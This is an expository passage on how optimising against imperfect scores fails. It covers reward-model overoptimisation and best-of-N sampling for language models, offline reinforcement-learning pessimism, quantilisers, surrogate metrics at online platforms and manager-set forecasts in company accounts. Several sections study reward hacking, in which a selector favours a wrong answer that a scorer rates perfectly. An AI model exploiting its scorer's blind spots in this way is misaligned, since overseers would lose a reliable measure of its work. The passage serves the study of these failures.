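The average score of the chosen answer rises with each row of the table, so the score alone does not show when to stop searching.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When a smaller model chose among the answers, they could describe true quality by the formula

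quality gained = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output. For best-of-N, that measure is log N − (N − 1)/N. The constants a and b depend on the scorer. Quality peaks at d = a/2b and then falls. Larger scorers, and those trained on more data, generally allowed greater gains.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explained the pattern without assuming a particular curve. They proved a limit on the shortfall, meaning how much worse the chosen answer is on average than an ideal one. With quality measured from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

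shortfall ≤ C/N + ε√N

C measures how rarely the model produces ideal answers. If there is one ideal answer and the model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. The scorer's typical error, ε, is the square root of its average squared error on the model's answers. The first term shrinks as the sample grows, because a good answer becomes more likely to appear. The second term grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare answers, and the scorer can be badly wrong about those without much effect on its average error.

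Huang and colleagues also constructed problems in which best-of-N does lose about ε√N, so the upper limit is not simply too cautious. Even with the ideal N, if the scorer's error falls by a factor of 1,000, the shortfall that best-of-N can guarantee falls by a factor of only about 100, while the best possible method's falls by the full 1,000. The ideal N also varies from question to question, and a user has no direct way to find it.

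Best-of-N does better when no ideal answer is extremely rare in the model's output. If N is also chosen well, the method's guarantee improves in proportion to the scorer's accuracy, so a more complicated method may be unnecessary.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly a high score can favour any one answer. It aims to choose each answer with probability

(chance that the model gives it) × max(0, score − λ)/β

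The user sets β, which controls how cautious the program is. The program then sets the threshold λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example above, β = 0.1 makes λ zero. A correct answer then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.99/0.1, or 99%, and the deceptive answer has a probability of 0.001 × 1/0.1, or 1%. With the ideal sample size, best-of-N gives a correct answer only 95% of the time.

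The program first uses one sample of answers to estimate λ. It then goes through a second sample one answer at a time, accepting each with a probability that rises with how far its score exceeds λ, and stops at the first one it accepts. In the example, this means taking the first answer that scores well instead of searching for the highest score. Once the samples are large enough for the method to work, making them larger takes more time but barely changes the chance of choosing the deceptive answer.

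Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several language models and the OASST reward model. With best-of-N, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. With InferenceTimePessimism, accuracy rose and then levelled off. On some tasks, though not all, it also peaked higher than with best-of-N.

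The method still depends on choosing β well. In the example, β = 1 makes the method so cautious that the chance of a correct answer is only 19%, barely better than taking the model's first attempt. With β = 0.00001, the threshold rises to 0.99 and the program always chooses the deceptive answer. The best β depends on C and ε, which are usually both unknown. Estimating ε requires checking the scorer against true quality, and a check of a few hundred ordinary answers would probably miss an error that affects one in a thousand.

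## Whether pessimism keeps value estimates honest

A pessimistic optimiser gives each option a score that the option's real value should not fall below, then picks the option with the highest score. If the scores are true lower bounds, the chosen option will be worth at least its score.

Suppose a buyer estimates that one business is worth 290, with an error whose standard deviation is 40, and that another is worth 260, with an error whose standard deviation is 15. Subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate gives 210 and 230, so the buyer picks the second business. Shrinkage led to the same choice earlier, but it is meant to produce estimates that are right on average, while pessimism produces deliberately low ones.

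The margin subtracted from each estimate has to grow with the number of options compared. Among a hundred equally good businesses, the largest overestimate averages 2.51 standard deviations, so a buyer who subtracts two would still be disappointed on average.

When the bounds do hold, they also limit how much the optimiser can lose by being cautious:

value of chosen ≥ bound of chosen ≥ bound of best = value of best − margin on best

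The loss is therefore at most the margin on the best option, however wide the margins on bad options are.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, applied this principle to policies that train in a world model learned from a fixed dataset. They replaced the model's reward with

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action, and λ converts this error into lost value. They proved that the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return, provided that u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough.

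In the maze with a false hole in the wall, no state is worth more than 1 and γ is 0.9, so λ = 0.9 is large enough. Suppose the agent passes through the hole on the second of its three moves. The model's prediction for that move is completely wrong, so u must be 1. The penalty, discounted by one step, is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which cancels the predicted return of 0.81. If u is 0 for the other moves, the agent takes the real route, worth 0.53.

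However, nobody can calculate the model's true error without knowing the real environment. Yu and colleagues trained several networks, each of which predicts the next state and a margin of error, and set u to the largest predicted margin. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to tune. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such methods now typically use ensemble disagreement, which is how much the networks' predictions differ.

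Neither measure would help if every network confidently predicted that the agent would pass through the wall, which is the same problem as critics sharing an error. The optimiser now searches for a high penalised return, so it favours errors that u fails to detect.

The penalty usually helped in experiments. Yu and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Adding the penalty to MBPO, the short-rollout method described earlier, raised the average score from about 24 to 37 and improved results on 11 of 12 datasets.

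The penalty also allowed new behaviour. Yu and colleagues rewarded a robot for jumping, using only recordings of it running as training data. The penalised method earned a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO without the penalty. The best recorded run would have earned 1,809. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since used a similar penalty to train policies for physical robots.

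### Halting in unfamiliar territory

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used a stricter rule. If any two of its four models disagree about the next state by more than a set threshold, the rollout enters a halt state, where the agent receives a reward of −κ at every later step. The agent therefore cannot take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground, as it can under MOPO. Like *MOReL*, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts in unfamiliar regions, but without the negative reward.

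Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's return in this pessimistic model can exceed its real return by at most

2γRα/(1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors about where the agent starts. Here R is the largest possible reward and α is the model's largest error in the regions it treats as known. The proof assumes a detector that treats a region as known only when it can guarantee an error below α. Disagreement among four networks gives no such guarantee.

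Even so, in tests on four simulated robots, the return in the pessimistic model followed the real return closely and never substantially exceeded it. Without the halt state, policies learned well at first, but on three of the robots their real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

A critic can be pessimistic without a world model. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the critic's training that lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of actions in the data. The method, known as CQL, minimises

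α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × usual squared error

If the critic is a simple table of values, each update gives

Q(s, a) = usual target − α[π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

where π(a|s) is how often the policy takes the action and β(a|s) is how often it appears in the data for that state.

Suppose the recorded agent turned left 90% of the time and right 10%, while the new policy turns right 60% of the time. With α = 1, the update lowers the value of turning right by 5 and raises the value of turning left by 0.56. The average value under the new policy falls by 2.8. CQL can therefore overrate a particular action even though it underrates the policy as a whole. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the reduction in average value equals the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, a standard measure of how far the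 policy has moved from the recorded behaviour.

The guarantee requires α to be large enough to outweigh the noise in the data, and the policy to change slowly. The proof also assumes that the data include every available action for each recorded state. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover actions missing from the data, which cause the most concern, although the penalty still pushes their values down.

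Kumar and colleagues compared estimated and real returns on three tasks. CQL's estimates were too low on all three, while the other methods tended to overestimate, even when they took the minimum of several critics' estimates. CQL did especially well on mixed data. It scored 91.1 when trained on a mixture of random and expert walking, while no other method scored above 2.7.

### Staying close to known behaviour

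Another approach limits how far the optimiser can move from trusted behaviour, so nobody has to know where the estimator is wrong. The simplest version is the quantiliser, which Taylor proposed in 2016. It ranks the options that a trusted source would produce and picks at random from the top fraction q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so a rare error can do only limited harm.

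The language model from the earlier example answers correctly 10% of the time and, once in a thousand attempts, gives a wrong answer that gets a perfect score. A quantiliser with q = 10% picks a correct answer 99% of the time. With q = 0.1%, it always picks the deceptive answer, and with q = 20% it is right only half the time.

The protection weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. If it picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely.

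In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) limit how far the policy moves from a trusted base policy, measured by how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Comparing only the actions could miss a small change with a large effect, such as when a driver turns the wheel slightly too far at a bend and leaves the road.

Their method assumes that the score and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 under the base policy. In one of their examples, average traffic speed stands in for short commutes, and the two go together when people drive normally. The method maximises

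return according to the score − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

χ² compares how often the two policies visit each situation, and σ is the standard deviation of the score under the base policy. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some situation and the new policy spends 50%. The penalty is 2.1σ if the correlation is 0.9, and 0.7σ if it is 0.99.

Laidlaw and colleagues studied badly chosen rewards, but the calculation is the same when the score is a mistaken forecast. Comparing visits worked better than comparing actions alone in all their experiments, which covered traffic, epidemic control, blood-sugar control and a language model.

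The method works without detecting individual errors, but it requires a value for r, which is hard to estimate when the true reward is unknown. The correlation also gives no information about situations that the base policy never enters. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that the original guarantee is weak in the worst case. They instead train the policy to perform well under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the score. Their guarantee also holds only for policies that stay within situations the base policy visits.

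### Penalised methods can fail with a perfect model

MOPO and similar methods are usually thought to succeed because their penalty stops the policy from exploiting errors in the world model. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true rules. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty became zero. If model errors were the only problem, performance should have improved.

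The table shows D4RL scores for MOBILE, a leading penalised method, and for RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose. Each score is an average over three datasets.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true rules | RAVL, true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 97.0 |

MOBILE failed because, like MOPO, it uses short rollouts. Suppose each rollout lasts two steps and starts from a recorded state A:

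A (recorded) → B → C (rollout stops)

The first step trains the value of A towards a target that includes the value of B, and the second trains the value of B towards a target that includes the value of C. No step starts from C, so nothing corrects its value. Sims and colleagues call C an *edge-of-reach state*, a state that the agent can reach on the last step of a rollout but never earlier, whatever its policy.

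If the critic values C at 50 when it is worth 10, the error spreads to B and then to A, and the policy learns to head for C. One network usually produces all the estimates, so raising the estimate for B can also raise the estimate for C, which makes B's next target even higher.

In one set of experiments without the penalty, value estimates rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, exploiting the model's errors could have caused this only if the model had predicted rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the sampled rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones.

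Sims and colleagues also built a simple task in which an agent moves around a flat surface. Even with the true rules, training with ten-step rollouts eventually produced a policy that moved the agent towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. Supplying the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, 0.4% of those sampled, solved the problem completely.

The usual penalties seem to have worked partly by accident. Models tend to be least certain far from the recorded data, and edge-of-reach states tend to be there too, so a penalty on uncertain predictions also keeps the agent away from those states.

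RAVL takes the minimum of several critics' estimates, usually ten, instead of penalising model uncertainty. The estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states because none of the critics has been trained there. Taking the minimum is still pessimism, but about the value function instead of the model. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, so model errors may matter more elsewhere.

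### Averaging over plausible models

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) drop the penalty altogether in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 world models on the same data and treats each as a plausible version of reality. It looks for the policy with the best average return across all the models, whereas a pessimistic method would choose the one with the best return in the worst plausible model. NEUBAY's policy also has a memory, so it can learn from what happens after deployment.

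They illustrate the difference with two slot machines and 100 plays. The data covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a pessimistic agent always plays the first machine and wins about 50 times. Another agent tries the second machine ten times, then stays with whichever seems better. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, this agent wins about 90 times. If it pays out 10% of the time, the agent wins about 46 times. Trying the second machine can therefore gain about 40 wins and risks losing about 4.

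This advantage depends on being able to play again. If there is only one play, and no reason to think the second machine better or worse than the first, comparing their expected payoffs gives no reason to choose the second. Many decisions about long-run value, such as whether to buy a toll road, are closer to a single play.

NEUBAY has no penalty to control overestimation, so it uses long rollouts instead. As in TD-MPC2's plans, each target adds up predicted rewards and ends with a value estimate, whose weight after H steps is γ^H. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 95% after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps.

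To keep such long predictions usable, Ni and colleagues added a form of normalisation that limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. They also stop a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Stricter limits produced shorter rollouts and lower average scores on 12 D4RL datasets:

| Disagreement at which a rollout stops | Average score |
|---|---|
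| Highest in the data | 80.1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 |

When the shorter rollouts failed, the value estimates were far too high. So although NEUBAY has no penalty, it still depends on disagreement between the models to show where they are unreliable.

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with other methods on 33 datasets. It had the highest average score on seven, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

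| Type of dataset | Number | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow | 15 | 3 |

Pessimistic methods still do better when the data contains competent behaviour but little variety. On one such dataset for the Hopper robot, NEUBAY scored 54.2, compared with 110.8 for the best pessimistic method. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY raised its score to 105.8. On a group of maze tasks for a four-legged robot, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method with a world model. On these tasks, however, adding a penalty made NEUBAY worse.

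All these scores may be better than a user could expect in practice. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for someone who has only recorded data.

### How long should a rollout be?

These results seem to conflict with those for MBPO, which worked best with short rollouts. The safe horizon also seems to favour short rollouts, since it shrinks as the model's error grows. But it reflects only the model's errors, and a target that ends in a value estimate can also be wrong because of errors in the critic.

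The agent on the ledge shows how the two errors trade off. It earns a reward of 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the model leaves out a 1% chance of falling at each step. The table gives the error in the target when only the model is wrong and when only the critic is wrong, with values that are 100 too high.

| Rollout length | Only the model is wrong | Only the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 95 |
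| 64 | 24 | 53 |
| 512 | 49 | 0.6 |

A longer rollout helps if the model is more reliable than the critic and hurts if it is less reliable. MBPO could rely on its critic because the agent kept acting in the real environment, which corrected the critic's mistakes. With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the critic at edge-of-reach states, so short rollouts need a pessimistic critic or a penalty that happens to keep the agent away from those states.

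NEUBAY also varies rollout length, continuing only while its models broadly agree, whereas the MBPO experiments used the same length wherever a rollout started. MOReL can use long rollouts for a related reason. Ni and colleagues explain that it can plan up to 500 steps ahead because its halt state removes the critic's estimates from unfamiliar regions. The failure that Sims and colleagues found with short rollouts may therefore not apply to the original MOReL, although they list it among the methods that would fail.

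### The cost of caution

A pessimistic agent may never try a good option that its data barely covers. Ni and colleagues added penalties of increasing strength to NEUBAY. A mild penalty barely changed the average score on the 12 D4RL datasets, but the strongest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4. Heavy penalties did the most harm on low-quality data, where the best actions are often rare or missing.

CQL has a similar weakness. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that CQL's scores fell as the share of random behaviour in a mixed dataset rose. Staying close to the data helps less when most of the data is bad, although these datasets also contained fewer expert examples to learn from.

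Kidambi and colleagues proved that if a dataset leaves out some of what the best policy does, there are tasks in which no method that learns only from that dataset can match that policy. Their method reached a return of 3,663 on the Ant robot with data from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with data from random movements.

A company that deducts a large margin from the estimated value of every unfamiliar project faces the same problem. It will mostly fund the kinds of project it has funded before, so it learns little about the others and has no reason to reduce the margin.

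## Short-term measures that stand in for long-run outcomes

A company can learn about an unfamiliar kind of project sooner if early results predict later ones. A video service that redesigns its home page can't wait a year to see how many subscribers stay, so it might count how often they return in the first week. An early measurement that stands in for a late outcome is called a *surrogate*. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, but typical experiments last between three days and three months.

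### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one forecast. They start with past records of people whose long-run outcome is already known, and estimate

index(s, x) = expected value of [Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of surrogates, and X is background information from before the treatment, such as age. They then take an experiment that assigned a new treatment at random, and calculate the index for everyone in it. The predicted long-run effect is the average index of the treated group minus that of the control group. The index does the same job as a value function, since it predicts the eventual outcome from a person's state part of the way there.

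The prediction is correct on average if two further assumptions hold. *Surrogacy* means that, among people with the same surrogates and background, the treatment makes no difference to the expected outcome. *Comparability* means that the surrogates predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the past records. Athey and colleagues show that neither assumption can be tested with the data used for the forecast, because nobody in those data has both a recorded treatment and a recorded outcome.

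### How a harmful change can get a good score

Suppose the video service's records show that a new subscriber who is active on d days of the first week has a (40 + 5d)% chance of staying for six months. Subscribers average three active days, so 55% stay. The service then tests daily reminders, which raise the average to 3.4 days, and the index predicts that 57% will stay. But the reminders also annoy people, which lowers the chance of staying by 3 points at any given level of early activity. As a result, only 54% stay, a 1-point drop instead of the predicted 2-point rise.

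A second surrogate could fix this. Suppose 5% of subscribers normally mute the app in their first week, and these people are 20 percentage points less likely to stay than others who are equally active. If the reminders raise the share who mute it to 20%, an index that includes muting subtracts another 3 points and predicts the correct loss. The prediction is correct because muting captures all the harm from annoyance in this example.

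Confounding can also make surrogacy fail, even when every effect of the treatment passes through the surrogates. For example, people with more free time may both use the service more and stay longer, which would inflate the link between active days and retention. If an extra active day caused by the reminders adds only 2 points to retention instead of 5, the true loss is 2.2 points. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring this kind of confounding makes the index overestimate long-run effects.

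The reminders are an example of the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines this as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The trial gave the drugs or a placebo only to patients whose premature beats the drugs could suppress. According to NEJM Journal Watch, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early.

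### Evidence that surrogates can work

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, in the 1980s. A randomised trial had followed 5,445 people there for nine years and found that the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. To see whether early data could have predicted this, Athey and colleagues fitted the index to data from three other parts of California and applied it to Riverside. The table compares the index with a simple forecast that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

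| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the simple forecast after six quarters was nearly twice the true value. The index was almost right by then, partly because those six quarters made up one sixth of the nine years being averaged.

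Athey and colleagues also used the full nine years of data to test the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no clear sign that the programme affected employment by another route. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere. The estimate was still good, perhaps because a difference that is the same for treated and untreated people cancels out when the two groups are compared. A researcher with only the first six quarters would have had to assume surrogacy without being able to test it. Without that assumption, the same data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

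*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger check at Netflix. The A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, compared 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. Zhang and colleagues used the first 14 days of data on a measure to predict its average over 63 days, then checked whether the prediction would have led to the same decision as the actual 63-day result.

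The forecasts and the full results agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version was significantly better, significantly worse or neither. But 79% of the full results were not significant, so always forecasting "neither" would have been right that often.

The launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions that qualified for launch on the index, 79% also had significantly positive full results, and none was significantly harmful in the full results. The index identified 65% of the versions that qualified on the full results. Zhang and colleagues calculated that running about 53% more experiments would make up for the missed improvements, which seems feasible when each test takes two weeks instead of nine. However, the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and 63 days is a short time in the life of a subscription.

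Sigerson and colleagues' experts likewise thought that effects rarely change sign over time. Microsoft reported finding no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But companies run few long experiments and usually stop the ones that start badly, so there is little public evidence on reversals.

### Scoring a few changes or searching for the best

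Zhang and colleagues applied their index to past tests, so nobody had designed the tested changes to raise it. Their results therefore provide less evidence about what happens when a company uses an index to generate changes.

Suppose the video service could make 1,000 different changes. The index is exactly right about 990 of them, none of which would raise retention by more than 1 point. For the other ten, as with the reminders, the index predicts a gain of 2 points but retention falls by 1. A check on 200 changes picked at random would include about two of the bad ones, so the index would look 99% reliable. A team that designs ten changes without regard to the index has about a 10% chance of including a bad one, but a program that scores all 1,000 and keeps the highest will always choose a bad one. Shrinking the winner's estimate corrects for luck in the test results, but the index would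 overrate these ten changes no matter how many users were tested.

One expert at the workshop called this "metric gaming". A platform might find that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days, and then send everyone a notification every 7 days. Athey and colleagues give a similar example with advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error, since curiosity alone may not keep people there.

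Optimising an index can still work when there are few options. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide which *Boston Globe* subscribers should get discounts, then checked the results against 18 months of actual revenue. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on the full 18 months. Choosing discounts by revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the newspaper's existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues note that the comparison between the index's policy and one trained on the true outcome had little statistical power. Choosing among discounts also gives an optimiser far fewer errors to exploit than choosing among millions of videos.

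### Recommender systems trained for the long term

A recommender system chooses what to show each time someone opens an app. Older systems mostly predict the next click, but several companies now train theirs on surrogates for long-term use. *Impatient Bandits* (2023) notes that a reward learned this way is a surrogate index, and that designers may need to test its assumptions.

Live tests have found small gains. On the Chinese video app Kuaishou, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) tested a recommender trained on the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a video's author. Over two months, the recommender raised weekly retention by 0.021% and watch time by 0.131%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a recommender partly on users'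 answers to satisfaction questionnaires. Watch time and reported satisfaction both rose.

Pinterest, where people browse and save images, found that a surrogate could help on average while harming some users. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behaviour that preceded a lasting rise in activity. Saving images and exploring a topic in depth were good signs. Clicking on many things without going further was often a bad sign, after adjusting for how much each user had seen.

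Wang and colleagues also trained the recommender to avoid images that people opened and then left in less than a second. Overall engagement with the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention was trending downwards among less regular users. Regular users became much more likely to take a later action, such as saving an image, once they had looked at an image for about one second. For less regular users, the increase came after about half a second, so the one-second rule had counted some of their real interest as rejection. They lowered the limit for less regular users to half a second and adjusted the weight of the penalty. In a month-long test, daily and weekly use then trended upwards for both groups.

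The Pinterest tests lasted three or four weeks, which may be too short. Sigerson and colleagues' experts said that, as a rule, effects keep the same sign over time, but they named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions. Facebook turned off some of its protections against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more content. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but above that of a comparison group after three months. An optimiser that searches for early engagement could easily favour clickbait. It might also raise its forecasts by making its users more predictable.

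### Choosing and refreshing surrogates

Platforms increasingly learn surrogates from past experiments instead of ordinary user records. Because an experiment assigns users at random, differences in their free time should average out between the groups. But if one group happens by chance to contain keener users, its early engagement and retention will both be higher, even when the product is identical. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves, measure the effect on the surrogate in one half and on retention in the other, and look for a relationship across many experiments. Sigerson and colleagues caution that most organisations have too few long experiments to learn an index this way, and that a simple early version of the long-run measure is often hard to beat.

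Netflix has also judged surrogates by the decisions they lead to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past tests to estimate how much different launch rules would have raised the company's main measure of success. A new surrogate did better than the existing one, and Netflix adopted it.

Sometimes the true measure is available by the end of an experiment but is very noisy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, therefore bases the decision on

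a × effect on surrogate + (1 − a) × effect on true measure

With the settings of Chou's main simulation, the approximate formula for the best weight gives a = 0.93 when each group has 1,000 users and a = 0.21 when each has 10,000. Larger experiments measure the true outcome more precisely, so the surrogate helps less.

An index can also go out of date as users and products change. Wang and colleagues at Pinterest store each day's sequence of actions and calculate surrogates from it as needed. This has cut the time needed to try a new surrogate from about three weeks to two days. *PROXIMA* (2026) checks an existing surrogate for groups of users for whom it fails, as the one-second rule did.

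When users join an experiment gradually, the outcomes of those who joined first can correct the index for everyone. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, recommends a method of this kind, called PPI++:

corrected effect = actual effect on early joiners + λ × (predicted effect on everyone − predicted effect on early joiners)

λ controls how much the index contributes. Suppose the index predicts that reminders will raise retention by 2 points among early joiners and by 2.2 points among everyone. If retention among early joiners actually fell by 1 point, the corrected effect with λ = 1 is −1 + (2.2 − 2), or −0.8 points.

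Chen compared the methods on an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hiding some outcomes at random. The index's estimate was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A test for disagreement between the index and PPI++ raised a warning in just 11% of trials, so passing such a test is weak evidence that an index is sound.

PPI++ requires that early joiners resemble later ones and that enough of them have had the outcome being measured. In a sample of 30,000 users from an advertising experiment where purchases were rare, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. The correction also can't begin until some outcomes have arrived. Until then, a company has to train its index on earlier groups of users and assume the same relationship still holds.

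## Company accounts and bank capital built on their own forecasts

A company's annual accounts have the same difficulty as a short experiment, because they must report on a year's business before most of its results are known. A builder may be halfway through a bridge, and a bank's borrowers may have twenty years left to pay. Reported profit therefore includes forecasts, usually made by the managers whose performance it measures.

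### Where forecasts enter the accounts

Companies report some assets at fair value, the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale today. Accounting rules sort these figures into three levels by the evidence behind them. Level 1 uses quoted prices for identical assets, such as listed shares. Level 2 uses other market evidence, such as the price of a similar bond. Level 3 uses inputs that outsiders can't observe, such as the owner's own forecast of a private firm's cash flows.

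The profit a company reports partway through a long contract depends on its forecast of the cost. Suppose a builder will receive 100 for a bridge and expects to spend 80. After spending 40, it counts the bridge as half finished and reports half of the expected profit, or 10. If the rest of the work will cost 60 instead of 40, the total cost will be 100 and there is no profit to report.

| Item | Assumption that moves profit | Who sets it | Example |
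|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 asset | Future cash flows and the discount rate | Managers, often with a hired valuer | Cash of 10 growing at 3% is worth 200 at a discount rate of 8% and 167 at 9% |
| Goodwill | Value of a business the company bought | Managers | See the next part |
| Long contract | Total cost of the work | Project managers and finance staff | A forecast of 80 instead of 100 adds 10 to profit at the halfway point |
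| Loan-loss provision | How many borrowers will default, and how much the bank will lose on each | The bank's risk staff | On loans of 1,000 with losses of 40%, forecasting 1.5% defaults instead of 2% adds 2 to profit |
| Equipment | Years of useful life | Managers | A $40,000 machine costs $10,000 a year over four years and $5,000 over eight |

Auditors review these assumptions but don't set them.

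If the bridge ends up costing 100, the early profit of 10 was wrong, but it may not have been dishonest. The accounts would look the same in any of three cases. The engineers may have sincerely expected to spend 80, which is an error. They may have thought any figure from 80 to 95 was reasonable, and the managers chose 80 because it gave the highest profit. Accounting standards require neutral estimates but leave room for judgement, so it would be hard to prove that using 80 broke them. Or the engineers may have told the managers to expect 100 and the managers still used 80, which is fraud.

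### A goodwill test, step by step

When a company buys a business for more than the value of its net assets (its identifiable assets minus its debts), it records the difference as *goodwill*. A buyer who pays 500 for a business with net assets of 350 records goodwill of 150.

American companies used to write goodwill off gradually, over as long as 40 years. In 2001 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, replaced this with a regular test for *impairment*, or lost value. Suppose the business has had a bad year:

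1. The managers assign the goodwill to a *reporting unit*, which is a division of the company or part of one. Here the unit is just the acquired business, with a book value of 500.
2. They estimate the unit's fair value. They expect cash of 24 next year, growing at 2% a year, and use a discount rate of 8%. The value is 24/(0.08 − 0.02), or 400.
3. They compare this with the book value and find a shortfall of 100.
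4. They reduce goodwill from 150 to 50, and the year's profit before tax falls by 100.

Under the original rules, managers also had to estimate the fair value of the unit's other assets and debts. If these came to 370, only 30 of the 400 was left for goodwill, and the loss was 120. The FASB has since removed this step, so the loss is now the shortfall, up to the full amount of the goodwill.

If the managers instead assume growth of 3.2%, the unit is worth 24/0.048, or 500, and there is no loss. The extra 1.2 points of growth removes a charge more than four times next year's cash.

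Managers can also avoid reporting the loss by choosing which unit to assign the goodwill to. Suppose they put the acquired business into a unit with an older business worth 250 that has a book value of 100. The combined unit is worth 650 against a book value of 600, so it passes the test even though the acquisition has lost 100. Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, point out that such choices are hard to challenge even afterwards. If the forecast cash never arrives, managers can blame the economy, and it would be hard to prove otherwise in court.

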